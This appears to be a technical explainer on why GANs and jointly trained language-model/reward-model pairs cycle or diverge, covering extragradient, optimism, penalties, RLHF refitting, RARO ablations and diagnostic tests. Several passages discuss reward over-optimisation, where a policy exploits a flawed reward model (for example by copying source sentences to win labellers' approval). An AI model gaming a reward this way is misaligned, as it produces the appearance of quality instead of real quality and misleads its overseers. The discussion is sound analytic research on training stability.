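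Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that adding an extragradient step stabilised Adam on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Without the step, performance dropped noticeably during training. But *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) found that the extragradient method was slower than Adam on images of clothing when each of its iterations was counted as two to account for the extra gradient.

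### Telling cycling from other faults

Because a swinging loss does not show what is wrong, it helps to save checkpoints regularly, generate images from the same random inputs at each one, and record the size of the discriminator's gradient separately for real and fake images. The table lists the signs to look for.

| Fault | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Earlier kinds of image disappear and return, with swings of steady size | Freeze the generator and see whether the discriminator settles |
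| Outward divergence | Swings or gradients keep growing | Lower the learning rate: a rotational spiral slows but does not reverse |
| Mode collapse | The generator makes the same few kinds of image at every checkpoint | Count the kinds with a pretrained classifier |
| Overpowering discriminator | It identifies nearly every fake, and the generator's gradient is close to zero | Pause the discriminator or switch to a loss with stronger gradients |
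| Sampling noise | Irregular movement with no repeating pattern | Use batches four times as large, which should roughly halve the movement |

Cycling and mode collapse are easy to confuse because in both, the generator may make only one kind of image at a given moment. In a cycle, though, the kind changes over time. Cycling also makes the weights' distance from a saved checkpoint rise and then fall, although weights that rotate at many different speeds may never return close to it.

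Freezing the generator turns the discriminator's task into ordinary optimisation on a fixed mixture of real and fake images. If the discriminator then settles, but both networks swing again when they train together, their interaction is the likely cause. If it keeps jittering, the step size or batch noise is more likely. If its parameters keep growing, it probably needs a stronger penalty or a tighter limit. In the unpenalised xy game with x frozen, for example, y moves by ηx at every step and never settles. With a penalty of −(γ/2)y², it settles at x/γ.

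Freezing the discriminator is less informative, because the generator can then do best by putting every sample where the discriminator's score is most favourable. The generator may settle at this collapsed output, but that would happen even in a healthy GAN.

Another check measures rotation directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training GANs with predictive projection centripetal acceleration*, proved that plain simultaneous steps in a bilinear game change the joint gradient F at right angles to F itself. Curvature would change it along F as well. To measure both, compute F before and after one update, using the same batch. If the update moved the weights by Δz and changed the gradient by ΔF, then in the earlier game with curvature μ and coupling b,

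μ = ΔF·Δz/‖Δz‖² and μ² + b² = ‖ΔF‖²/‖Δz‖².

If these measurements are 0.1 and 100, rotation dominates, and plain simultaneous steps need η below 2 × 0.1/100 = 0.002. In a deep network, the measurement describes only the direction the weights just moved, so it is worth repeating at several points in training.

Changing the update rule is another way to test whether rotation is causing the swings in training. Grimmer and colleagues trained a small GAN on CIFAR-10 and found that the update rule alone determined whether training diverged, cycled or converged, with the same pattern at other batch sizes. They attribute this to the coupling between the players. When coupling is strong, simultaneous updates move away from a resting point, while extragradient moves towards it. If ordinary training swings but a short extragradient run from a checkpoint settles, rotation is probably causing the swings.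 The resting point still needs checking, because extragradient can also settle at points that are not solutions.

Whenever Huang and colleagues' training diverged with only the real-image penalty, the discriminator's gradient on fake images exploded. Changing γ anywhere between 0.1 and 100 did not help. With both penalties, the gradients on real and fake images were about the same size, even early in training. A widening difference between them is a useful warning that training may diverge, and can also mean that the discriminator is starting to memorise its training images.

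### Other remedies and their costs

The next table compares optimism with its main rivals. Costs are relative to plain training with one step per network.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect in the xy game |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic update | Memory for the previous gradients | Converges for η below 0.577 |
| Extragradient | Twice as many gradients | Converges for η below 1 |
| Five discriminator steps | Three times as many gradients | Still orbits with alternating updates |
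| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Differentiating through the discriminator's gradient | Converges for small η |
| Weight averaging | Memory for a second generator | Gives a smaller orbit but leaves training unchanged |
| Consensus optimisation | About two more gradients per network | Converges for small η |
| Lookahead | Memory for a copy of both networks | Converges for suitable settings |

Extra discriminator steps add computation and still leave a problem near the solution. In the one-number GAN of Mescheder and colleagues, with a bounded Wasserstein discriminator, the best discriminator weight jumps from −1 to 1 when the generator passes the correct answer. A fixed number of small steps cannot move the weight that far. Mescheder and colleagues also found that giving the networks different learning rates did not make this GAN converge to its solution.

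A zero-centred penalty does make it converge, but its strength matters. With the original logarithmic loss, small errors in the one-number GAN decay at the rates

γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼).

Below γ = 1 these rates are complex numbers, so the pair still rotates as it approaches the solution. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears and both rates are 0.5. At γ = 10 the slower rate is only 0.025, so training would take about 20 times as long as at γ = 1. Training with an excessive penalty could therefore appear to have stalled.

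In Hamiltonian gradient descent, both players minimise the same quantity, H = ½‖F‖², which is half the squared length of their joint gradient. In the xy game H = ½(x² + y²), so the players move straight to the solution at (0, 0). In *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved that the method converges quickly when the coupling between the players is strong enough and every point with zero gradient is a solution. Without the second condition, the method can converge to a point that is not a solution. For example, when f(x, y) = (y² − x²)/2, the point (0, 0) is the worst position for both players, but the method still converges there because H is the same as in the xy game.

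Abernethy and colleagues note that pure Hamiltonian descent has had trouble training GANs. Consensus optimisation has worked better, including on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. It adds a multiple of the gradient of H to the ordinary step, which in the xy game has the same effect as giving both players curvature. It uses second derivatives only in products with a vector, and each product takes about as much computation as two gradients.

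Lookahead saves the weights, takes k ordinary steps, and then moves part of the way from the saved weights to the new ones. In the xy game with simultaneous steps, η = 0.1, k = 5 and a move of half the distance, Lookahead takes about 610 steps to get ten times closer to the solution, compared with 454 for the optimistic update. With k = 31 it takes about 30 steps, because 31 steps is half a turn around the solution, so the midpoint between the saved and new weights lies near the solution. In a real network the weights rotate at many different speeds, so no single k suits all of them.

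Li and colleagues also discuss "centripetal acceleration", whose simultaneous form is the same as the general optimistic rule. They compared it with other methods on 3θ² + φ² + 4θφ, minimising over θ and maximising over φ. Plain steps and centripetal acceleration converged to (0, 0), while three other methods diverged. But (0, 0) is not a solution, because moving φ in either direction raises the value, so converging there is not evidence of a better method.

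### What current GANs use

R3GAN combines the relativistic loss with the R₁ and R₂ penalties, Adam with β₁ = 0, and an exponential average of the generator's weights. It has no normalisation layers and no optimistic term.

R3GAN's training begins with a "burn-in" phase, in which several settings change gradually. The learning rate and γ start high, because the real and generated images are far apart and a strong penalty smooths the difference between them. β₂ starts low so that Adam can adapt quickly to changing gradients. Using 16-bit floating point (FP16) severely impaired training, but BFloat16, which covers a wider range of values, caused no trouble.

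The new loss accounts for only a small part of R3GAN's gain in image quality. On a dataset of faces, StyleGAN2, an established GAN, had an FID of 7.52, and removing its many special techniques worsened this to 12.46. The new loss improved it to 11.65, and changes to the networks improved it further to 7.05. Huang and colleagues explain that the loss made training stable enough to change the architecture. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

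*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) adopts R3GAN to generate embryo images from limited data, citing its stability. Feng and colleagues write that Adam is still the usual optimiser for GANs. Optimistic Adam is still available in software libraries, but it did not become standard practice. However, its β₁ = 0.5 version is close to the momentum-free Adam used in R3GAN.

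Penalties may have displaced optimism partly because they have a much larger effect when steps are small. In the xy game with η = 0.01 and a discriminator penalty of γ = 1, the penalty shrinks the squared distance from the solution by about 1% per step. Adding the optimistic correction increases that reduction by only about 0.01 percentage points, because its effect is proportional to η² and the penalty's is proportional to η. Optimism helps more when steps are large or when any penalty would move the solution.

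## When a language model and its reward model form a min-max game

A language model and a reward model trained together may or may not be opponents, depending on their losses. A developer can check this with a few lines of algebra.

### A test for the two losses

Write each model's objective as a loss to minimise, L_π for the policy and L_r for the reward model, and add the two. The models play a min-max game if the sum splits into a part that depends only on the policy and a part that depends only on the reward model:

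L_π + L_r = a(π) + b(r).

The two losses don't have to sum to zero, because a term that doesn't depend on a model's parameters adds nothing to that model's gradient. Both models' updates would be unchanged if the policy minimised L_π − b(r) and the reward model maximised it, where b(r) is the part of the sum that depends only on the reward model. The game is therefore still min-max when a loss includes a term that depends on only one model, such as the KL penalty on the policy.

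Models that fail this test can still cycle. Suppose the policy has one parameter, x, and the reward model has one parameter, y. Near a resting point, let the gradient of the policy's loss be cy and the gradient of the reward model's loss be dx. The eigenvalues λ of the Jacobian of the joint gradient then satisfy λ² = cd. In the xy game, c = 1 and d = −1, so the eigenvalues are imaginary and the parameters rotate around the resting point. With c = 1 and d = −4, the losses no longer sum to zero, but the parameters rotate twice as fast. If d = 0, the policy's parameter doesn't affect the reward model's gradient, and there is no rotation.

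### Sorting the common set-ups

| What the reward model does | Kind of problem | Can the pair rotate? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays frozen | Ordinary optimisation | No |
| Refits to fresh human labels | Moving target, no opponent | Not if it can fit the labels |
| Separates expert answers from the policy's | Min-max game | Yes |
| Gives the harshest scores the data allow | Min-max game | Yes, but the data damp it |
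| Judges a generator that earns reward by fooling it | General-sum game | Often |

Standard RLHF freezes the reward model while the policy trains, so only one model is learning at any time. Training with a frozen judge can still be a game between two policies, as in methods that train one policy to beat another in pairwise comparisons.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried both a frozen reward model and one they kept refitting. In the second version, people labelled the current policy's answers throughout training, and the researchers fitted the reward model once at the start and 19 more times after that. Each refit started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

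A two-answer example shows why this reward model isn't an opponent. Let the policy give answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and let people prefer A with probability q. Two sampled answers differ with probability 2p(1−p), so if w is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the Bradley–Terry loss has the gradient

∂L_r/∂w = 2p(1−p)(σ(w) − q).

This is zero at σ(w) = q for every p between 0 and 1. The policy affects how fast the reward model learns but not what it learns, so d = 0 at the resting point. This argument holds only if the reward model can represent people's preferences. A model too simple for that has a different best fit for each mix of answers, so its fit could move back and forth as the policy changes.

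Pessimistic training does create an opponent. Preference data pin down the scores of some answers and leave others uncertain, so a cautious developer might train the policy against the least favourable reward model that still fits the data. In its simplest form, the problem is

max over π, min over r of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ·(r's loss on the data).

The data term depends only on r and the KL term only on π, so this objective meets the test. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate objective for P3O, their method in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. It is a game between a policy and a learned preference model, and they solve it with gradient ascent–descent.

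The general-sum case arises when developers train a generator to produce convincing mistakes so that a reward model learns to catch them. Suppose the reward model gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets 1 when the reward model accepts a flawed solution, −1 when it rejects one, and 0 for a correct solution. The payoffs cancel on flawed solutions. On correct solutions, only the reward model gains or loses, by an amount that depends on both models' choices. The sum of the payoffs therefore can't be separated into one term that depends only on the generator's choices and another that depends only on the reward model's. The two models' strategies still rotate around the point where half the solutions are flawed and the reward model accepts half of all solutions.

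### Matching expert answers

The clearest min-max game comes from training on expert answers alone, without human comparisons. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from the idea that a good reward function is one whose best policy makes the experts' answers likely. For a given r, that policy is

π_r(answer) = π_ref(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms, averaging over expert answers and multiplying by β gives

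β · E_expert[log π_r] = E_expert[r] − β log Z + a constant.

The policy π_r maximises E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the maximum equals β log Z. Substituting it for β log Z turns the search for r into

max over r, min over π of E_expert[r] − E_π[r] + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reward model raises the experts' scores relative to the policy's, while the policy raises its own score and pays the KL penalty. Without the KL term, the objective for a single prompt is the sum over answers of

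(expert probability − policy probability) × r(answer).

This objective is linear in the scores for a fixed policy and in the policy's probabilities for fixed scores. It is a bilinear game apart from the shift by the expert probabilities, and it has the same form as the small Wasserstein GAN's objective, w·(v − θ).

If r can take any values, the KL term doesn't change the policy at the solution. The reward model can keep improving its objective as long as any answer's probability differs from the experts', so the policy must match the experts' probabilities exactly. β affects only the scores at the solution, which equal β log(expert probability / reference probability) plus an arbitrary constant. A reward model with limits on its scores may be unable to reach these values, in which case the policy ends up between the reference model and the experts.

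The derivation assumes that the policy finds its best reply to every r. The reward model would then maximise a concave function of the scores, and training would not cycle. In practice, the algorithm uses the current policy instead of the best reply and updates the two models in turn, so training is again a min-max game and can cycle.

Cai and colleagues' full method, RARO, also changes the payoffs. Its reward model is a critic that reads one expert answer and one policy answer, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. If it picks correctly, the critic gets 1 and the policy gets 0. If it picks wrongly, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. In a tie, the critic gets τ_crit and the policy gets τ_pol, so the game is constant-sum only if the two add up to 1. The settings tried on mathematics problems included 0.55 and 0.60, which add up to 1.15. With those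 values, both sides have some interest in ties, and the game is general-sum.

### Two answers, worked by hand

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the expert and the reference model each choose them equally often. Let θ be the policy's logit, so that p = σ(θ) is its probability of choosing A, and let w again be the gap between the scores. The objective becomes

w(½ − p) + β·KL,

and plain simultaneous steps are

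θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ηp(1−p)(w(t) − βθ(t))

w(t+1) = w(t) + η(½ − p).

Suppose the policy initially chooses A 73% of the time (θ = 1) and the reward model scores both options equally (w = 0). The reward model lowers A's score, and the policy then chooses A less often. The score gap is most negative when p reaches the solution at 50%, so p keeps falling. With no KL term and very small steps, w²/2 + cosh θ stays constant, so the policy's share of A swings between 73% and 27% forever, while w swings between about −1.04 and 1.04.

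Near the solution p(1−p) is about ¼, and a simultaneous step multiplies (θ, w) by the matrix

[1 − ηβ/4, η/4; −η/4, 1].

For β below 2, each step in the long run multiplies the squared distance from the solution by the determinant, 1 − ηβ/4 + η²/16. This is below 1 only if η < 4β, and the best step size is η = 2β. With alternating steps, the determinant loses the outward term η²/16 and becomes 1 − ηβ/4. Training then converges near the solution for any positive β, as long as η² + 8βη < 64. The upper limit on η is almost 8 for small β and about 4.9 for β = 1.

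| β | Simultaneous limit on η | Steps to cut the distance tenfold, simultaneous at best η | Steps, alternating at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,840 | 458 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 184,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 18 million | 46,000 |

Optimistic simultaneous steps converge here even without a KL term. The coupling is ¼, so their step-size limit rises from 0.577 in the xy game to about 2.3. At β = 0.001, they can use η = 0.4, which is a hundred times the limit for plain simultaneous steps, and they cut the distance to equilibrium tenfold in about 454 steps. Alternating plain steps are just as fast at β = 0.1, so optimistic steps are useful mainly when the KL penalty is small.

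It also depends on the answers being common. If the expert gives A only 1% of the time, the coupling falls from 0.25 to 0.0099. The optimistic pull is proportional to the square of the coupling. With η = 0.4 and no KL term, a tenfold reduction then takes about 294,000 steps. The pull from the KL penalty is proportional to the coupling itself, so alternating plain steps with β = 0.1 need only about 12,000 for the same reduction. Almost every individual answer a language model could write is rare, which favours the penalty.

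Human preference data can also damp the game. In the pessimistic version, if the data contain equal numbers of votes for A and B and λ = 1, the data term gives the reward model curvature, and the simultaneous limit at β = 0.001 rises from 0.004 to about 4. The term adds no curvature for answers that the data don't cover.

These values of η are raw gradient steps on a logit and a score gap, not Adam learning rates. Rewriting the example with a separate logit and a separate score for each answer halves the limit to 2β, because each step then moves both logits and both scores. In a network, a plain step of size η on the weights moves the logit as if its step size were η times the squared length of the logit's gradient. If that squared length were 1,000, a learning rate of 0.00001 would act like 0.01, well over the limit of 0.004 at β = 0.001. Adam rescales the steps again. Ziegler and colleagues'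 policy learning rates, 0.000014 for continuing stories and 0.000007 for summaries, therefore can't be compared with 0.004.

### Cycling and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation can happen when only the policy is learning, even though it can look like a failure of the game. The policy learns to produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers levels off and then falls.

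The standard demonstration is a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Lambert describes in course slides on RLHF. Asking people to label comparisons throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, starting at 3 million parameters, on its labels and then optimised against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method that samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it did not involve two learners interacting.

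In the two-answer example, suppose people favour B by half a point, but a frozen reward model favours A by half a point. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the training objective gives A about 148 times the probability of B. Training converges to that policy without any swings, even though it chooses the worse answer 99.3% of the time. Optimistic updates have the same fixed point, so they don't prevent this failure.

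| | Cycling | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's score | Rises and falls repeatedly | Rises, then levels off |
| Distance from the reference model | Swings | Usually grows, then levels off |
| Earlier kinds of answer | Return | Stay away |
| Effect of freezing the reward model | Swings stop | Continues |

Raising β reduces both problems, so if training improves afterward, you still can't tell which problem was the cause. Freezing the reward model is a more informative test. Both problems can also occur at once. In the expert-matching game, the policy spends part of every cycle exploiting scores that updates to the reward model will soon correct.

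Fresh labels address over-optimisation by correcting the reward model's errors that the policy has found, but an over-optimised policy produces few of the comparisons needed to correct them. With 99.3% of its answers the same, only about 1 in 75 pairs sampled from it contains both A and B. In Ziegler and colleagues' progress checks, people compared two answers from the current policy with two from the original model, and the reward model also trained on those comparisons. This helps because a pair with one answer from each source would differ half of the time in this example.

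Their results suggest that refitting matters more for some tasks than others. Policies trained with a frozen reward model continued stories in a given style as well as those trained with a refitted one. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with the refitted model about 65% of the time on news articles and 64% on Reddit posts, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Results varied a good deal between training runs, and the researchers could not afford to repeat many of them.

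Refitting the reward model can't correct an error that the labellers share. The summarising policy trained with 60,000 labels and a refitted reward model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. It copied 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned a poor standard, and the copying wasn't caused by cycling or by over-optimisation in the sense above.

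Gupta and colleagues criticise the KL penalty as a remedy because it depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on whether the reward model is reliable there. In a min-max game, the penalty also damps rotation, so lowering its weight β because the reward model seems accurate could start a cycle even if the reward model is accurate.

### An argument about what GANs teach

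Researchers have publicly disagreed about whether experience with GANs carries over to this kind of training. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by Barak and Edelman, argues that AI will be most useful for tasks with short-term, measurable goals. In one exchange in the comments, about AI systems that check each other's work, Barak wrote that jointly trained systems, like GANs, could collapse into a bad equilibrium, but that this was well understood.

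Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the dynamics would be very different from those of GANs and would depend on how people divided up the work and how well they could judge one system's output while another was attacking it. The commenter added that even GANs were not that well understood. Barak replied that he had meant only that researchers know the problem exists, not that they know how to solve it.

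The writer Gwern thought it premature to call the problem either unsolved or understood. Gwern saw no evidence that collapse persists in large GANs such as BigGAN, an image generator from 2018, and pointed to an explanation that GANs miss some kinds of image because each training batch has too little variety.

Barak then gave over-optimisation as an example from language models. If a policy pushes a learned score too far, the score can become negatively correlated with human judgement. One of the over-optimisation study's authors replied that its reward models had trained only on the original policy's answers, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new ones. This author expected repeated retraining to reduce over-optimisation and thought mode collapse in GANs was largely a separate matter.

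The test on the losses supports that last reply. Barak's example uses a fixed score, so it isn't evidence about joint training. Gwern's point about scale is relevant to games between a generator and a discriminator, but we can't learn from large image models what happens when people supply the labels. The commenter who stressed human judgement raised the hardest case for the test. If two systems try to persuade a person, their payoffs depend on how that person responds to argument, and nobody can write that response as a differentiable loss.

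### What changes with sampled text

Even when the losses form a min-max game, training on text estimates and applies gradients differently from training in the xy game. The policy gets only a score for each finished answer, not the score's gradient, so training estimates the policy's gradient by sampling answers, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely.

This estimate can be very noisy. In the two-answer example at p = ½, suppose the scores are 1.05 for A and 0.95 for B. The correct gradient for θ is 0.025, but a single sample gives 0.525 for A or −0.475 for B. The noise is 20 times as large as the correct gradient, and nearly all of it comes from the average score of 1, which has no effect on which answer is better. Subtracting the average from each score removes this noise entirely here. GRPO, the training algorithm used in RARO, similarly compares each answer's score with the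 average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

The reward model's noise is harder to remove. The reward model learns from how often the policy chooses A, which is estimated from K sampled answers per update. At the solution, this estimate has a standard error of ½/√K. With small optimistic steps and no KL term, the two-answer game ends up moving randomly around the solution, and the policy's probability of A typically differs from 50% by about 35/√K percentage points. That is about 9 points with 16 answers per update, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,250. Smaller steps don't reduce the difference, for the same reason as in the noisy xy game.

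Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy with PPO, which clips its objective to remove the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set ratio per batch. With a limit of 20%, a common choice, one batch can raise A's probability from 50% to about 60%, and the next two can raise it to 72% and then 86%. Clipping limits how much the policy changes per batch but not how much it changes in total, so it can slow a cycle without ending it. While the limit is active, the policy isn't taking plain gradient steps, so the threshold of 4β doesn't apply.

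The schedule may matter more than either. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising policy trained on 2 million answers in batches of 512, with four gradient steps per batch, or about 780 policy steps for each of the 20 reward-model fits. The reward model stays fixed between fits, so there is no movement in it for the optimistic correction to extrapolate. In some experiments, they also varied β to keep the KL divergence near a target. This adds another feedback loop, but a slow one, because β changed by at most 2% per update.

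They eventually recommended an even simpler schedule: collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and repeat. Their reasons were practical. Interleaved training was hard to debug and made careless labellers difficult to catch in time. The schedule also keeps the two models from learning at the same time, although training can still swing back and forth if each round overcorrects the last.

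RARO differs most from the textbook game because it uses one set of weights for both the policy and the critic, and each update adds the two roles' gradients. In the xy game, if x and y are the same number u, the first player's step is −ηu and the second player's is +ηu, so the steps cancel and every point is a resting point. The roles are less tightly tied in a real network, because the prompt specifies the role and the model can use its weights differently for each. But a saddle point requires that each player can move while the other stays still, and neither can when they share weights. The theorems about optimistic updates therefore don't cover this design, even with tie rewards that add up to 1.

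## How joint training of a language model and a reward model fails, and what steadies it

Some of the most detailed evidence on how this kind of training fails comes from RARO, the expert-matching method that uses one language model as both policy and critic. Cai and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and recorded what went wrong in each run.

### How the critic, the tie and the replay buffer work

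RARO's critic compares an expert answer with the policy's and writes out its reasoning before it picks one or declares a tie. A simpler critic would classify a single answer as the expert's or the policy's. That works while the policy is poor, but once the two look alike, the critic can only guess. The policy's reward is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.5.

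The tie option reduces this noise. For maths, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic that is right with probability q gets an average reward of q by picking an answer, so it does better by declaring a tie whenever q is below 0.55. In training, the share of ties settled at around 70% after about 150 steps. If the remaining verdicts split evenly between the two answers, the policy's reward has a standard deviation of about 0.28, a little over half that of the coin toss.

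The same payoffs can stall training. If the critic always declares a tie, every policy answer earns 0.6 and every verdict earns 0.55. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of samples, so neither role gets any signal about how to improve. A critic whose accuracy drops below 55% earns more by always declaring a tie, and once it does, little in training pushes it back.

The replay buffer stores every past question with the expert's answer and the policy's answer. Half of the critic's prompts come from the buffer and half from the current batch. The critic judges each old pair again, and the policy trains only on new answers, so the buffer adds no outdated rewards to the update.

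### What each part contributes

Cai and colleagues tested the parts on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Rewards stayed steady |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% | No distinct failure described |
| No tie option | 38.6% | No distinct failure described |
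| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied much more |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung severely after about 300 steps, and it ended by always declaring a tie |

Resampling the test questions gives each accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, treating them as independent. Removing the buffer lowers accuracy by 5.9 points, more than twice that. Using separate models lowers it by well under 2.7 points, so these results don't support the claim that every part is essential. Resampling also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be large when two models train together.

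The 35.4% comes from the checkpoint with the best validation score, not from the end of the run, so it probably understates the collapse. Without the buffer, the adversarial procedure did no better than the simplest alternative, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce expert answers and scored 35.7%.

With the buffer, RARO beat SFT but stayed behind a policy trained on rewards from a true verifier, a program that checks the answer:

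| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, so a critic can check an answer with a line of arithmetic. Checking a DeepMath answer can be as hard as finding it, which probably explains the larger gap there.

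A RARO step took 15% longer than a step of training with the verifier on Countdown (310 seconds versus 270) and 32% longer on DeepMath (330 seconds versus 250). RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its rewards are useful. Cai and colleagues consider the extra steps a bigger drawback than the extra time per step.

Swings in reward don't always ruin a run. When a 7B model learned to write poems, the rewards of both roles swung even with the buffer in place. The validation score also swung but trended upward, and the final model's poems beat the human ones in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, against 5.9% for SFT. On Countdown with a 3B model, accuracy rose and then fell during training, but it did the same with the true verifier, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the critic is at fault.

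### Rotation or forgetting

Cai and colleagues describe the failure without the buffer as the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks and the critic forgetting the tricks it had learned to spot. Cycling and forgetting are different faults. In the xy game, the players cycle even though each responds correctly to the other's current position. Forgetting happens inside a single network, even without an opponent, when training on new data damages what the network learned from old data.

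The expert-matching objective suggests how to tell them apart. If every answer has its own score, gradient steps change that score in proportion to the answer's expert probability minus its policy probability. For an answer that experts sometimes give, this difference can be positive or negative, so the score can rise and fall forever, which is rotation. For a trick that no expert would write, the expert probability is zero, so the score can only fall or stay the same. If a critic that once rejected the trick starts to accept it, rotation does not explain the change. The likely cause is that the answers share weights, so updates meant for other answers also moved this score.

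Three tests would separate the two faults:

- Save pairs in which the policy's answer is clearly wrong, and retest the critic on them as training continues. If its accuracy on old pairs falls, it is forgetting. If accuracy stays high while the rewards swing, rotation or a supply of new tricks is more likely.
- Freeze the policy and keep training the critic on the policy's current answers. Any loss of accuracy on old pairs is then forgetting, because no opponent is moving.
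- Remove the buffer and train with extragradient steps instead. These damp rotation but do nothing to preserve what the critic has learned.

A lower learning rate would not separate them, since it slows both. Cai and colleagues report none of these tests. Their comparison with and without the buffer shows that the critic needs old examples, but it does not directly show why.

### Why a replay buffer is somewhat like averaging

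With the buffer, the critic trains against a mixture that is half the current policy and half the average of all earlier policies. This avoids the problem with averaging network weights, because samples pooled from several policies are exactly samples from their mixture.

The idea resembles fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player plays the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. In finite min-max games, the players' average choices then converge to an equilibrium. But in RARO only the critic trains on its opponent's past choices, and it takes small gradient steps instead of finding its best reply.

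Those differences matter in the xy game. Let y play the critic, and let its gradient use the same half-and-half mixture. With very small steps,

x changes at the rate −y

y changes at the rate ½(x + x̄),

where x̄ is the average of x since the start. As x swings from side to side, x̄ shrinks towards zero, but its own small swings lag a quarter of a turn behind. The lag feeds the motion, and in the long run the size of the swings grows with the square root of time. Without the buffer they would stay the same size. A buffer therefore doesn't cure pure rotation, and even makes it slightly worse.

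The buffer does counter forgetting, since old tricks stay in the critic's training data. Its large benefit on DeepMath therefore suggests that forgetting was the main problem there, while the swings that remained on poetry could be rotation. The evidence is indirect because RARO also has tie rewards, shared weights and a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), all of which this calculation omits.

The length of the buffer also matters. Suppose the policy uses a trick only during the first 30 of 300 steps. In a buffer that keeps everything, the trick makes up 10% of the stored answers and 5% of the critic's prompts. In a buffer that keeps only the latest 50 batches, the trick is gone 50 steps after the policy last used it, so in a slower cycle the policy could return to the trick when the critic has not seen it for some time.

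### More critic training and bounded rewards

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses such a 50-batch buffer. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert behaviour, and the paper's method, R-AIRL, infers one from experts' written reasoning. A separate critic estimates the probability D that a piece of reasoning is good, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). The critic trains alone for 250 steps, then makes three updates for each policy update. The method also clips extreme rewards.

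They tested the effect of clipping but not of removing the buffer. With a 3B model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 58% without clipping and between 52% and 58% with five clipping limits. Clipping adds almost no computation, but these results give no reason to expect it to help much.

How often the critic gave a score made a far larger difference. A 7B model reached 85.8% on GSM8K with one score at the end of each answer, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. SFT reached 70.1% and a true verifier 89.0%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the failure to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisy. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, but this count is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of the three options for each model and dataset.

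The formula that turns the critic's output into a reward can also affect stability. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this in simulated robots and simple video games, where a policy learns to imitate an expert's actions. Let ℓ be the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes an action than the policy does. Three common rewards treat a tenfold difference very differently:

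| Reward formula | Expert does it a tenth as often | Equally often | Expert does it ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | −2.40 | −0.69 | −0.10 |

The second formula gives nearly the same reward to all overused actions, so a poor policy gets little guidance about what to stop doing. The third does the same for actions that the policy neglects. R-AIRL's reward has the form of the first. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new formulas and kept those that brought the policy closest to the expert. The formula they found beat the established ones on tasks that were not used in the search, averaged over 16 runs. It may not carry over to language models, but the choice of formula is easy to test.

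### Giving the policy credit for correct answers

If the critic treats every expert answer as good and every policy answer as bad, it can succeed by recognising style. It could then rate a policy's answers as bad even if they were all correct, because they were worded differently from the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues make this criticism of adversarial distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers while a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. One of their examples is *Black-box on-policy distillation of large language models*, a November 2025 paper by Ye and co-authors. They also took the idea of training the critic alone at first from that paper.

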